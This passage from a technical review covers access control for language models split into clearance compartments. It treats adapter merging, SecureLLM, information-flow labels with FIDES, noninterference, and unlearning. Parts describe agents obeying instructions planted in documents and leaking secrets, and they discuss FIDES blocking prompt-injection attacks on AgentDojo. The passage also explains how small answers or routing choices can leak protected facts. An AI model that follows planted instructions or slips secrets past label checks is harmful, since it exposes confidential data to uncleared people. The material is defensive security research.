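| SimpleQA | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
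| RCV1 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

On SimpleQA, the gap for a user with a single clearance was about 0.50. A second clearance therefore removes more than half of the benefit under Activate or Merge, and none under Union. The pattern is similar with Mistral.

The two averaging methods, Activate and Merge, work less well as the number of compartments grows. Jayaraman and colleagues report "catastrophic" degradation for Activate beyond two compartments. Merge does better than Activate from three onwards but also declines, while Union keeps its advantage even beyond four. With either averaging method, an employee who may read everything, such as the head of research, would probably have the least useful assistant.

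The access control still works. Jayaraman and colleagues' membership tests separated the active compartments from the others with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.96 on SimpleQA under Merge. But averaging makes an audit less sensitive. At a threshold that misidentified 1% of outside texts as training texts, the simplest test recognised 81% of the training texts when one SimpleQA adapter was active, 47% when two were merged, and 42% under Activate.

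### Worse than no access

Fleshman and Van Durme got worse results with AdapterSwap. The table compares the perplexities from their access test with those for an average of the retriever's top two or three adapters.

| Base model | One adapter | Two | Three | Right adapter withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 4.2 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 16.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.1 | 588 | 1,456 | 68.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 15.2 |
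| Mistral-7B | 1.9 | 34.8 | 43.0 | 28.2 |

With Mistral, Gemma and Llama-2, a user with full access and a mixture of two adapters gets worse predictions than a user who isn't allowed to use the right adapter. Mistral's pair included the right adapter 88% of the time, so the retriever isn't the cause. Fleshman and Van Durme also started every adapter from the same random values, which earlier work had identified as necessary for mixing.

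The test is somewhat biased against mixing adapters, because each page comes from one website and only one adapter was trained on that website. Adding a second adapter can only hurt performance. Fleshman and Van Durme point to earlier evidence that mixtures help with questions outside every adapter's subject. Still, most questions from a person with several clearances will concern one compartment, and a system that averages adapters by default would make those answers worse.

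For those questions it is better to pick only one adapter. AdapterSwap's retriever usually picks the right one, and newer routers need no training. Fleshman and Van Durme's SEQR chooses by the size of each adapter's effect on the question. *LoRAWeaver* (2026) instead compares the effect's direction with a stored "prototype", the direction of the adapter's typical effect, and finds that direction is a better guide than size. But the prototypes may reveal something about the data used to compute them, so an organisation would have to protect them too.

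The problem can arise even for a user with one clearance. Because AdapterSwap splits large compartments, two facts from the same compartment may be in different adapters.

### Why merging fails

Averaging two adapters may work poorly when they push the same weights in conflicting directions. If so, a method that takes the directions into account should do better. *PermDoRA*, from June 2026, tests this idea with DoRA adapters, a variant of LoRA that separates the direction of a weight change from its size. It compares ordinary averaging with a "geometry-aware" method that averages the directions as points on a sphere and handles the sizes separately.

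The two methods performed almost identically on SimpleQA. Whether merging two adapters or three, both had an accuracy of about 0.53% with Llama and about 1.2% with Mistral. *PermDoRA* concludes that the geometry of the weights matters little, and that adapters interfere with each other later, in the network's nonlinear processing.

The conclusion may be right, but these numbers can't establish it. In the same paper, Llama with no topic adapter answered 0.66% of questions on three of the topics. The merged adapters therefore did no better than using no adapter, and two methods that both fail completely will score about the same whatever the reason. *PermDoRA* also explains the result by saying that the adapters' changes are nearly parallel in practice, but it reports an average cosine similarity of about 0.15, which is an angle of about 81 degrees, or nearly perpendicular.

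The paper is also inconsistent about how much a single adapter helps. The gain in SimpleQA accuracy is 0.1178 in the text but 0.0114 in the main results table, about a tenth as much. The larger figure is an average over three selected topics (art, history, and science and technology), but the choice of topics is unlikely to explain the difference. If the main table covers all ten topics and the other seven had gained nothing, the average would still be about 0.035. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so neither figure is a safe basis for a decision.

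Two other papers from 2026 support the negative result with better evidence. Both train one adapter per document, so their adapters hold much less than a compartment would. *Where Should a Document Live* (2026) merged the adapters of five documents in four ways, and the scores were within about one point of each other on every dataset. It attributes the failure to composing separately trained adapters, whatever the method.

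*Mostly Reading* (2026) shows why a company could easily miss the failure in its own tests. It tested adapters in two ways. One test asked questions with the document in the prompt. The other left the document out and used newly worded sentences, each stating one of its facts with a blank to fill in. With the document, merged adapters kept 93% to 101% of the score of the document's own adapter, but randomly chosen adapters kept 88% to 97%, so this test mostly measures reading skill. Without the document, merges of 16 or more adapters recovered only 12% to 16% of the advantage of a document's own adapter, and the true figure could be zero. One adapter trained on all the documents together recovered 94%.

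So Union's advantage in Jayaraman and colleagues' experiments probably isn't specific to their datasets. If the company wants one set of weights that contains the facts of two compartments, it should train those weights on data from both.

### Running the adapters separately

Alabdulkareem and colleagues keep the adapters apart until the last step. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. Their system, SecureLLM, works as follows:

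1. The software loads the adapters that the user's clearances allow.
2. It runs the whole model once for each adapter on the same text.
3. For each possible next token, it keeps the largest of the scores.
4. It uses these scores to choose the token and adds it to the text.
5. It repeats the process with the longer text.

Suppose one adapter was trained on the subject and gives the right word a score of 9 and a wrong word a score of 2. The other adapter was not trained on it and gives them 1 and 7. Averaging the scores produces 5 and 4.5, which is almost a tie. Taking the higher score for each word produces 9 and 7, which keeps the right word clearly ahead. But the wrong word would win if the second adapter gave it a 10.

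*DOMBA*, the alternative way of training on restricted data, takes the opposite approach to SecureLLM's maximum. It combines two models through "minimum-bounded aggregation", which suppresses a word if only one model gives it a high probability. This suits users who should not learn information that only one model was trained on. SecureLLM's users are cleared for everything their adapters were trained on, so the maximum makes sense for them.

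Alabdulkareem and colleagues tested SecureLLM on three invented databases, each with two or three tables. A program generated English questions and the correct database queries. The questions avoided the exact names of tables and columns, so the model had to remember them. Some questions needed information from two or three databases, which makes this the only one of these access-control experiments that clearly tests whether a model can connect compartments. Jayaraman and colleagues test an easier task, answering questions about either compartment for a user with two clearances.

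The score is a normalised tree edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn the model's query into the correct one, so zero is a perfect match. SecureLLM averaged 0.19, compared with 0.78 for PEM Addition and 1.95 for LoraHub, two earlier methods that combine adapters' weights. Those averages include questions about a single database, so the table separates these from questions that span several databases, using averages calculated from the published results.

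| Method | One database | Several databases |
|---|---|---|
| LoraHub | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| PEM Addition | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Strongest adapter response within each layer | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| SecureLLM, largest logits | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| One adapter trained on all three databases | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| The same, also trained on questions that span databases | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The third row shows another method by Alabdulkareem and colleagues. It runs each adapter separately only within a layer and keeps the strongest response for each number. It loses most of its advantage when a question spans databases.

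The model in the fifth row is close to Union, and it does worse than SecureLLM on questions that span databases. Each of its training examples used a single database, so it may have learned never to mix them, whereas SecureLLM can switch adapters in the middle of a query. Joint training works once it includes questions that connect the databases, so the training data for the pretraining engineer's Union adapter should include worked examples that need both the recipe and the architecture. Someone with both clearances has to write or check those examples.

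It is unclear how far SecureLLM's result extends beyond databases. In a database query, each table name comes from one database, so a single adapter can usually predict the next token. Explaining why a model handles long documents badly takes more than switching between two vocabularies. Some information can pass between the adapters, because each one processes the text that the others helped generate. If the recipe's adapter generates a sentence saying that a filter removes very large files, the architecture's adapter can use that fact in the next sentence. This could work well with a model that reasons in writing before it answers, but Alabdulkareem and colleagues tested only database queries on Llama-2-7B.

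The edit distance also does not show how many queries would run. A distance of 0.2 could mean one wrong column name, which is enough to make a query fail. Alabdulkareem and colleagues report no exact-match rate for SecureLLM.

Running each adapter separately takes more computing time, because a user with two clearances needs two complete runs of the model for each token, and the head of research needs four. *PermDoRA* suggests that merging the adapters does not approximate separate runs. It compared merged adapters with a reference that runs each adapter separately and averages the logits. The KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of predictions are and is zero if they match, was large, at about 3.6 for two adapters and 4.0 for three.

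*AC-LoRA*, published at NeurIPS 2025, also combines responses but gives more weight to the adapters that fit the question. It compares the question with stored embeddings of each adapter's training documents, then uses the similarity scores both to select adapters and to weight their responses. If the recipe adapter scored three times as high as the architecture adapter, it could have three times the influence. This should limit the damage on questions about one compartment. On a question that concerns both equally, the weights would be about equal, and the result may be close to a plain average.

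*AC-LoRA* claims to match or exceed the best existing methods for mixing adapters on two datasets. Many of those methods do badly on facts, so this is a low standard, and a comparison with joint training would be more informative. The stored embeddings are also a second copy of the sensitive documents, much like a retrieval index.

### Leakage or good separation

*PermDoRA* and Jayaraman and colleagues use the same distinguishability index but disagree about what a high value means. *PermDoRA* measured an average AUC of 0.65 for single adapters on three SimpleQA topics, and it treats any value above 0.5 as a sign that the adapters leak information about their training data. Jayaraman and colleagues measured 0.98 with the same base model, benchmark and type of membership test, and treated it as evidence that access control works.

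The two readings assume that different people are running the test. Suppose the architecture compartment contains a memo about a failed design. An auditor who turns on the architecture adapter wants the test to show that the model has learned the memo, whereas a privacy researcher worries that an outsider could use the same test to find out that the memo exists.

For compartments, the auditor's reading is usually correct. Anyone who can use the architecture adapter is cleared to read the memo, so learning that the memo exists does no harm. A test for leaks to the code-repair agent would leave the architecture adapter off and compare the memo with similar text left out of all training. The AUC should then be 0.5. The privacy reading applies when people are allowed to query data but not read it, as when a hospital lets researchers request statistics about patients without seeing their records.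 It also applies when a thief copies the adapter file.

On the auditor's reading, 0.65 is a poor score because it suggests that *PermDoRA*'s adapters learned little of their compartments' content, which fits the very low accuracy in the paper's main results. An adapter that had learned nothing would score a perfect 0.5 on the privacy reading, so a low score is reassuring only if the adapter is also useful.

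### An agent with two clearances

The experiment agent holds clearances for reinforcement learning and inference code. Suppose it has three questions. The first is how large a penalty the reward rules impose for overlong answers, which only the reinforcement-learning compartment covers. The second is which part of the inference code decides the order of requests. The third is why training slows down halfway through a run, and neither compartment contains the whole explanation. In this example, the rewards gradually teach the model to write longer answers, until the inference code runs short of memory and starts discarding intermediate results that it later has to recompute.

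| Method | First two questions | Third question | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one adapter | Good if the router picks correctly | Half of the explanation | One run per token, no new training |
| Activate | Much worse than with one adapter | Probably poor | One run with both adapters active, no new training |
| Merge | Much worse than with one adapter | Probably poor | One run; a new merged file when either adapter changes |
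| SecureLLM | Nearly as good as one adapter | Promising, but tested only on database queries | Two full runs per token |
| *AC-LoRA* | Probably good if the similarity scores are right | Uncertain | Runs every selected adapter; stores embeddings |
| Union | Best | Good if training included similar questions | A new training run whenever either compartment changes |

These entries are judgements from the experiments above, since nobody has tested such an agent on real research data.

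An agent can also use the adapters one after another, an option the table leaves out. It can use the reinforcement-learning adapter to find out what changes during a run, put the reply in a new prompt, and use the inference-code adapter to find out what longer answers would do to the server. Each query uses one adapter at full strength, and the information is connected through the text of the prompt, which language models do well. The agent has to know what to ask, and the second prompt contains information from both compartments, so the company has to decide who may read the reply.

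Retrieval makes the same connection more simply, because the agent can place passages from both compartments in one prompt. *Where Should a Document Live* directly compares adapters with putting the document in the prompt, which the access-control papers do not do. On questions about a single document, Gemma-3-12B scored 68.9 with the document in its input and 50.8 with an adapter trained on it. The first figure assumes that a search has already found the right document, so a real system would do somewhat worse. Even so, the adapter is well behind on facts even without being combined with another.

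For the invented company, it probably makes sense to train Union adapters only for pairs of compartments that many people use together and that change slowly, such as the recipe and the architecture. The inference code changes too often for that, so the experiment agent would do better to read the current code through retrieval and use the reinforcement-learning adapter, if it uses one at all, for judgement about training runs.

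## Whether a model's answers can carry classification labels

When the experiment agent copies an answer from the reinforcement-learning adapter into a prompt for the inference-code adapter, the second adapter's answer may contain secrets from both compartments. The server checks the agent's clearances before loading either adapter, but the agent can still paste that answer into a bug report or send it to another agent. If the answer carried a label listing the clearances its readers need, ordinary software could restrict access to each copy.

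Armed forces met this problem in the early 1970s, when they wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor, developed a mathematical model for the US Air Force. The model gives every file and every running program a label, which consists of a level such as Secret and a set of compartments. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its set includes all of the other's compartments. There are two main rules:

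- No reading up: a program may read a file only if the program's label dominates the file's.
- No writing down: a program may write to a file only if the file's label dominates the program's.

The rule against writing down exists because a trustworthy person may run an untrustworthy program. The head of research would not publish the data recipe, but a program running in the head's account could contain hidden code that copies it into a file everyone can read. An AI agent that obeys an instruction planted in a document creates the same danger. The rule blocks the copy whatever the program's purpose. It also requires the head to log in with fewer clearances to write something for the code-repair agent.

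### Combining two labels

Dorothy Denning's 1976 work on information flow extended labels from whole files to the data inside a program. She arranged the labels in a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a "join", the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the resulting rule for data z derived from x and y as

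ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

where ℓ is a label and ⊔ is the join. The invented company has no levels, so a label is just a set of compartments and the join is the union of two sets. An answer drawn from the architecture and reinforcement-learning adapters needs both clearances. Three of the six holders have the first and two have the second, but only the head of research has both.

| Adapters behind the answer | Who may read it |
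|---|---|
| Data recipe and architecture | Head of research, pretraining engineer |
| Architecture and inference code | Head of research, serving engineer |
| Reinforcement learning and inference code | Head of research, experiment agent |
| Any of the eight other combinations of two or more | Head of research only |

The label has to cover everything that could have influenced the answer: the adapters, the prompt, any retrieved passages and the earlier conversation. Every answer from a Union adapter trained on two compartments must therefore carry both labels, even if the question concerns only one. With credential gating, one model has learned all four compartments, so under Denning's rule only the head of research may see its answers, even those unrelated to any compartment. Separate adapters and retrieval are much better suited to labelling, because the software can identify which compartments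 it used.

### Noninterference with one expert per compartment

Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) brought this approach to language models in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*. One of their examples is a company that wants a coding assistant trained on its internal repositories, although each engineer may read only some of them. Tiwari and colleagues train a small "expert" on each compartment and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Each expert is an older type of adapter than LoRA, made of extra layers inserted into the network.

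They give a formal definition of noninterference, the property that supporters of separate adapters rely on. The training data D consists of compartments d₁ to dₘ, and a user may read the compartments in a set a. For any query x, and any second dataset D′,

if dⱼ = d′ⱼ for every j in a, then M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x)

M_D(a, x) is the probability distribution over answers from a model trained on D. Compartments a user can't read must not affect the probability of any answer or the point at which the answer stops.

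Jayaraman and colleagues' definition of a relevant response depends only on which weights produced the answer. Noninterference is stricter because it also covers how the system chose those weights.

The difference matters because many systems with several experts use a gate, a component that picks the experts for each query, and developers usually train it on all the data. Suppose the serving engineer asks about long inputs, a topic covered in both the architecture and inference-code compartments. Training the gate to recognise text from the data recipe also changes how it ranks those two compartments, so it might pick the architecture expert with one recipe and the inference-code expert with another. The engineer's answer would then depend on the recipe, even though the system never ran the recipe's expert.

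Tiwari and colleagues designed three gates to prevent this:

- If the user names the relevant compartment, the system checks that the user may read it. It then looks up how well each permitted expert predicted sample text from that compartment.
- If the user names no compartment, the system converts the start of the user's text into an embedding and compares it with an average embedding for each permitted compartment. Each average comes from that compartment's data alone.
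- To handle very large numbers of compartments, another version first sorts them into groups of similar ones. For each query it finds the nearest group, using a centre calculated only from the compartments the user may read.

The grouping version does not seem to meet Tiwari and colleagues' own definition. It forms the groups in advance from all the compartments, so a change in a forbidden compartment could move a permitted one into a different group and change which experts answer. The leak is probably tiny, and a company can avoid it by comparing embeddings directly, which they found fast enough for tens of thousands of compartments.

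The chosen experts then each predict the next token, and the system takes a weighted average of their predictions. An expert's weight is its share of the total probability that the experts assigned to the text so far. If three experts assigned that text probabilities in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1, their weights would be 60%, 30% and 10%. The calculation uses only permitted experts, so it reveals nothing about the others.

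### Accuracy and overhead

Tiwari and colleagues tested two models that are small by current standards. They trained GPT-2 on 50 Reddit forums and OPT on 79 code repositories, treating each forum or repository as a compartment. They then drew hundreds of random sets of permissions and measured perplexity.

On Reddit, access to one forum reduced perplexity by an average of 11.5% relative to the public model alone. Access to all 50 reduced it by about 38%, compared with 48% for an insecure model trained on everything together. On code, access to all the repositories reduced perplexity by 44% to 62%, depending on the programming language, compared with roughly 75% for the insecure model. Merging the experts' weights worked less well than averaging their predictions, reducing perplexity by at most 29% on Reddit.

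These figures are weak evidence of how well the experts remember secrets. When Tiwari and colleagues withheld the forum that a text came from but left many others available, the greatest improvement fell by only 8%, and for Python code by only 4%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning how Reddit users or programmers write, which an expert can learn from a neighbouring compartment. An expert couldn't learn the data recipe's exact proportions that way, because they are in no other compartment.

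The added delay was at most 1.9%. With 10,000 compartments, generating 500 tokens took 10.6 seconds instead of 10.4. But keeping the delay this small took three times the hardware, because the system ran three experts at once on three graphics processors, each using about 13% more memory than the ordinary model.

The accuracy and speed results also come from different settings. By default, the gate received 10,000 tokens before choosing experts in the accuracy tests, but only 100 in the timing test. It needed as many as 8,000 tokens to identify some forums correctly. An engineer's question might be 50 tokens long, so the gate would probably choose less well in practice unless the engineer named the compartment.

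### AdapterSwap's retriever

By the same definition, AdapterSwap does not achieve noninterference for users who can access more than one adapter, because Fleshman and Van Durme fit its retriever on samples from every compartment. If the company rewrote its data recipe, the retriever might rank the architecture and inference-code adapters differently for the serving engineer. The software removes the recipe's adapter only after the recipe has influenced the ranking.

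The leak is likely to be small. If the engineer has two adapters available, each question reveals at most one bit, which is the adapter the retriever selected, and that selection depends mostly on the question. An agent that sent thousands of carefully varied questions might learn something about the subjects in a forbidden compartment, but it would struggle to recover a sentence. These conclusions follow from the definition, not from a demonstrated attack.

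The repair is also easy, because the company can fit a separate retriever for each set of clearances, using only the compartments in that set. Fleshman and Van Durme say that refitting takes little compute. If the company keeps each compartment in one adapter, only the four holders with several clearances would need a retriever.

### Labels for agents at run time

An agent reads files, calls tools and sends messages, so its software has to update the labels as it works. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a Microsoft system called FIDES that does this:

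1. Each message and tool result carries the set of people who may read it. When the agent combines two sources, the system keeps only the readers that both sets have in common.
2. The model's reply gets the combined label of everything in its input, because there is no precise way to trace which parts influenced it.
3. When the model asks to use a tool, ordinary code checks the labels first. It allows a message only if every recipient may read the information in it.

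A second label marks data as trusted or untrusted. It stops the agent from taking consequential actions based on, say, an email from a stranger.

A simple agent soon gets stuck under these rules, because one restricted document raises the label of the whole conversation. FIDES can hide such a document in a variable and show the model only the variable's name. If the head of research tells an agent to forward the latest reward rules to the experiment agent, the first agent can pass on the variable without reading the rules. If the first agent needs a summary, a second model with no tools can read the document and store the summary in another variable.

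Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted attacks. A simple agent built on GPT-4o fell for 152 attacks. With label checks, no attack succeeded against it or against FIDES. The checks also blocked legitimate work, as these completion rates without attacks show:

| Tasks | Simple agent, no checks | Simple agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
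|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, handled the variables better and widened FIDES's average lead over the simple agent from 8 to 16 percentage points. But the experiment hid data only because it was untrusted, never because it was confidential. It is good evidence that checks in ordinary code can stop planted instructions, but it doesn't show how much work an agent could finish in a company with four compartments.

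FIDES in this form also leaves some routes unchecked, including the agent's final reply to the user, which is the most important route in a system that answers questions about secrets. Costa and colleagues note that the check could be moved. *SPA* (2026) checks every item before displaying it.

FIDES also tracks what the agent sends but not what its choices reveal. Suppose an agent opens a ticket for the code-repair agent only if an architecture memo reports a failed test. The ticket's existence then reveals the failure, even if the ticket doesn't mention the memo. *SPA* handles this by applying a condition's label to every action that depends on it, so the ticket would require the architecture clearance. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) goes further and proves noninterference for any agent written in its small programming language, although the proof does not cover what an observer learns from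 whether a program finishes.

Labels also work only if they cover every channel between agents. If two agents can write to a folder that the labelling software does not track, a secret can pass between them without its label.

### Labels that only rise

Denning's join can make a label more restrictive but never less. The experiment agent first reads some inference code, so its notes are open to the four holders with inference-code clearance. It then asks the reinforcement-learning adapter about a training run, and everything it writes afterward in the conversation requires both clearances. When it later reports an ordinary bug in the inference code, the code-repair agent may not read the report, although nothing in it concerns reinforcement learning.

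Security researchers call this label creep. It is worse for language models than for most programs because a model's input may mix dozens of documents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls tracking labels through a language model an open problem, and says that for now the output has to carry all the input labels. Unlabeled documents make label creep worse if the system treats them as top secret to be safe.

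Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, reduce label creep by finding out which documents the model needed:

1. The model answers the question with all the documents.
2. For each less restrictive label, the system removes the documents above that label and measures how well the model still predicts its original answer.
3. If the prediction gets worse by no more than a set tolerance, the lower label is a candidate.
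4. The model writes a new answer using only the documents that the chosen label allows. The system discards the original answer and returns the new one.

The last step makes the method much safer than relying on a guess about which documents influenced the answer. If the system wrongly removes a document that mattered, the new answer may be worse, but it can't contain the document's text. The same method could work with adapters. If the architecture adapter alone would have given nearly the same answer as two adapters together, the company could rerun the model with only that adapter and release the new answer to everyone cleared for the architecture.

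The method identified exactly the right labels 86% of the time on made-up personal records, with 14 documents per question. Asking Llama-2 models which documents they had used succeeded only 2% to 13% of the time, though a current model might do better. On pairs of news articles, the method lowered the label in 39% to 57% of the cases where this was possible. It needs extra runs of the model, and in the worst case the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of documents.

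Siddiqui and colleagues say that the returned answer depends only on documents at or below its label. This is true of the answer's text, but the choice of label depends on all the documents. A reader who receives an answer with a low label therefore learns that the secret documents were not needed. This is a small leak, like the one from a gate's choice of experts, and strict noninterference would forbid it.

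### Releasing information downward

If an answer contains a secret, removing unnecessary sources does not help, and someone has to decide whether people without the clearance may see it. Bell and LaPadula allowed for this by exempting certain trusted programs from the rule against writing information to a lower classification level, but it is hard to decide what deserves that trust.

FIDES partly addresses this problem by limiting how much information can get out. The second model can be restricted to yes or no, or to a choice from a fixed list, and the label records the restriction. A policy might let a yes-or-no answer cross a boundary that would block a paragraph. But a series of small answers can still reveal a protected fact. For example, the share of computer code in the pretraining data, to the nearest percent, has 101 possible values, so seven yes-or-no questions are enough to find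 it. The company would need to limit the total information released as well as the size of each answer. It would also have to keep untrusted documents from influencing the request, or an attacker could use them to choose the questions.

Automatic labelling needs limits too. *APPA* (2026) lets software label unlabelled data, but checks each label against a limit someone set beforehand, so that a faulty classifier cannot mark a secret as public.

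Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that the Pentagon will begin a small trial within six months to test how far it can rely on AI for such decisions. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions, which designated officials have made until now. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce misclassification, but that errors might also happen faster. He added that an adversary could piece together a secret from separately declassified items. A person or program checking each item alone would miss this.

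### DOMBA's statistical release

*DOMBA* is designed to make release automatic by suppressing secrets as the model generates text. It divides an organisation's access levels into two halves and trains one model on the documents in each half. To serve users with access level B, it also trains the other half's model on B's documents. Both models have then been trained on B's secrets, while only one has been trained on any other secret.

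For each possible next token, the system computes a relative probability, which is the token's probability divided by the geometric mean of all the tokens' probabilities. It then combines the two models' values r₁ and r₂, for example with the harmonic mean:

2r₁r₂ / (r₁ + r₂)

Suppose a secret word has a relative probability of 50 in the model trained on it and 0.5 in the other, while an ordinary word has 20 in both. A plain average would give the secret word 25.25 and the ordinary word 20, so the combined output would probably reveal the secret. The harmonic mean gives the secret word 0.99 and leaves the ordinary word at 20.

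*DOMBA* proves a limit on how much more likely, in relative terms, the combined model can make a word than either model alone. With the harmonic mean, the limit is twice the square root of the typical ratio between the two models' values, so a typical ratio of 4 gives a limit of 4. No other way of combining the models could guarantee less than half this limit. *DOMBA* reports usefulness comparable to models without protection.

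A limit of 4 still leaves some risk of leakage. The answer depends on every compartment, so Denning's rule would give it all four compartments' labels. Giving it only B's label means judging the remaining risk acceptable. The limit also protects a secret only if the two halves do not share it, so *DOMBA* needs to keep access levels with common secrets in the same half.

The invented company might have no valid way to split its compartments. The architecture and the inference code describe the same network, the data recipe may refer to how the architecture handles long files, and the reinforcement-learning notes may cover the server's memory. If these links connect all four compartments, all four must go in the same half. *DOMBA* also leaves the case of users with more than one access right to future work, and four of the company's six holders have more than one.

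The company would probably need a person to approve each release of its most valuable secrets. Only the head of research could review an answer that combines the architecture with the reinforcement-learning methods. Unless the company cleared more reviewers, its agents would soon produce such answers faster than one person could read them.

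## Whether deleting an adapter withdraws the knowledge

An organisation sometimes has to withdraw knowledge, such as when an engineer changes teams, a project closes, or a supplier's contract ends and the organisation must destroy what the supplier sent. If it has trained adapters on the material, it can change who may use them, delete them or retrain them, and each option guarantees something different.

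### Three kinds of revocation

Ending one person's access is the easiest, because the invented company can do it by editing its permission table. If the pretraining engineer loses clearance for the data recipe, the server stops loading the recipe's adapter from the engineer's next query, and the noninterference argument covers that query and all later ones. The company also has to close open sessions and stop any agents still running with the engineer's old permissions.

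The company can remove a whole compartment by deleting its adapter file. Suppose it abandons its reinforcement-learning methods and wants nobody to be able to query them, including administrators and future intruders. Once the file is gone, only the base model and the other adapters remain, and none of them was trained on the material, so the removal is exact. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which studies models that process images as well as text, gives a short proof that restoring the weights from before fine-tuning removes what the model learned in fine-tuning without damaging anything the original model knew. The paper also proves that, under its assumptions, removing knowledge from the original training always damages some other knowledge.

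Removing one document is harder, because an adapter mixes all of its compartment's documents in the same weights. The company has to delete the adapter and train a new one on the remaining documents. The model may still be able to produce the deleted document's facts if other documents repeat or imply them. Suppose the company deletes a memo that gives the total size of its pretraining data. If one remaining document gives the amount of computer code in the data and another gives the code's share of the total, the model can still calculate the total. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) addresses this problem by looking for chains of related facts that lead back to the deleted one and trying to break each chain.

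### Retraining one adapter

Fleshman and Van Durme tested removing documents with the same 21 websites and measure they had used for access control. They measured how well each adapter completed certain pages, removed those pages from its training data, retrained it, and measured again.

| Base model | Perplexity before removal | Perplexity after removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 2.9 | 13.4 |
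| Gemma-7B | 1.7 | 25.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.8 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.4 | 15.4 |

The retrained adapters predict the removed pages much worse than the original adapters did. They still do somewhat better than the system did without access to the website's adapter, a test in which Llama-2, for example, scored 15.2, probably because they have learned the site's style and subjects from its other pages. The guarantee comes from the retraining procedure, since an adapter cannot memorise a page it was not trained on. The test mainly confirms that the original adapters had memorised a lot.

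Fleshman and Van Durme say that retraining one adapter is up to 80 times more efficient than fine-tuning on the whole dataset. The gain depends on the size of the compartment. Their smallest website has 1% of the pages and their largest has 8%, so retraining the largest adapter would be only about 12 times more efficient. If the invented company's four compartments were equal in size, retraining one adapter would be four times more efficient. Splitting each compartment among several adapters could increase the gain, but then two related facts might end up in different adapters.

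While the new adapter trains, the company must either withdraw the old one at once, which leaves everyone with that clearance without an assistant, or keep serving it even though it retains information from the document. Keeping it is fine if the contractual deadline for deletion is a month away, but not if someone put the document in the wrong compartment and uncleared people can now query it. The system's retriever may also need refitting if the deleted document was among its sample texts.

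### Sharded training

The idea of limiting how much an organisation must retrain is older than adapters for language models. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed it in response to laws that let people demand the erasure of their personal data. Under the paper's strict definition of success, training on a document and then unlearning it must produce the same distribution of models as never training on it. The definition uses distributions because training involves random choices. Two runs on the same data produce different weights, so comparing the weights of two models proves little.

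Their method, SISA, stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

1. The organisation divides its data into shards, with each item in exactly one shard.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard.
3. Within a shard, it adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the model before each new slice.
4. To answer a query, it combines the models' outputs, for example by majority vote.
5. To delete an item, it goes back to the copy saved before that item's slice and retrains only that shard's model from there.

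With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled 8 deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a harder image-recognition task, SISA handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell by 19 points. The speed-up was small because 39 deletions spread at random over 20 shards leave only about three shards untouched. Accuracy fell because each model was trained on too little data, and starting from a model already trained on other images reduced the loss to about two points.

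Adapters always start from a trained base model, so they avoid the worst of this accuracy loss. But a company that deletes documents one at a time from every compartment will still retrain constantly, so it should collect requests and process them together where it can. Bourtoule and colleagues also suggest grouping the items most likely to need deletion. The invented company, for example, could put everything it licenses from outside suppliers in one small adapter.

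### FlexOlmo

LoRA adapters may be too small for some bodies of data. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with much larger removable parts, developed at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. It is for organisations that want to contribute to a shared model without handing over their data and to be able to withdraw later.

FlexOlmo is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has several parallel blocks of weights, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Developers normally train all the experts and the router together on all the data. In FlexOlmo, each data owner trains one expert alone:

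1. Ai2 trains a public model with seven billion weights on a trillion tokens of web text and gives it to every owner.
2. The owner copies the model's feedforward blocks, which hold much of its knowledge, and places the copy beside the original.
3. The owner trains the copy on 50 billion tokens of private data. The original blocks and the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, stay frozen.
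4. The owner also trains a list of numbers rᵢ for the router, starting from the average embedding of some of the private documents.
5. Ai2 puts all the experts into one model and stacks their lists to form the router.

For a token that the model represents as x, expert i gets the score rᵢ·x, which is high if the token resembles the owner's data. The layer's output is

y = Σ pᵢMᵢ(x)

where the sum covers the experts with the highest scores, Mᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and the weights pᵢ come from the scores. To withdraw, an owner's expert and its list rᵢ are deleted, and nothing else has to change.

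 The finished model has 37 billion weights and uses four of its eight experts at a time.

Experts trained separately usually work badly together because they diverge during training. In FlexOlmo, every owner trains an expert alongside the same frozen public model, so each expert learns to complement that model and, indirectly, the other experts. In a smaller test with three private datasets, the average score was 46.7 with this coordinated training and 38.8 without it, compared with 36.9 for the public model alone. The private experts are still never trained together, so the router isn't trained to choose between two of them. Shi and colleagues therefore subtract a little from each private expert's routing score, so that the router uses a private expert only when it fits clearly better than the public one.

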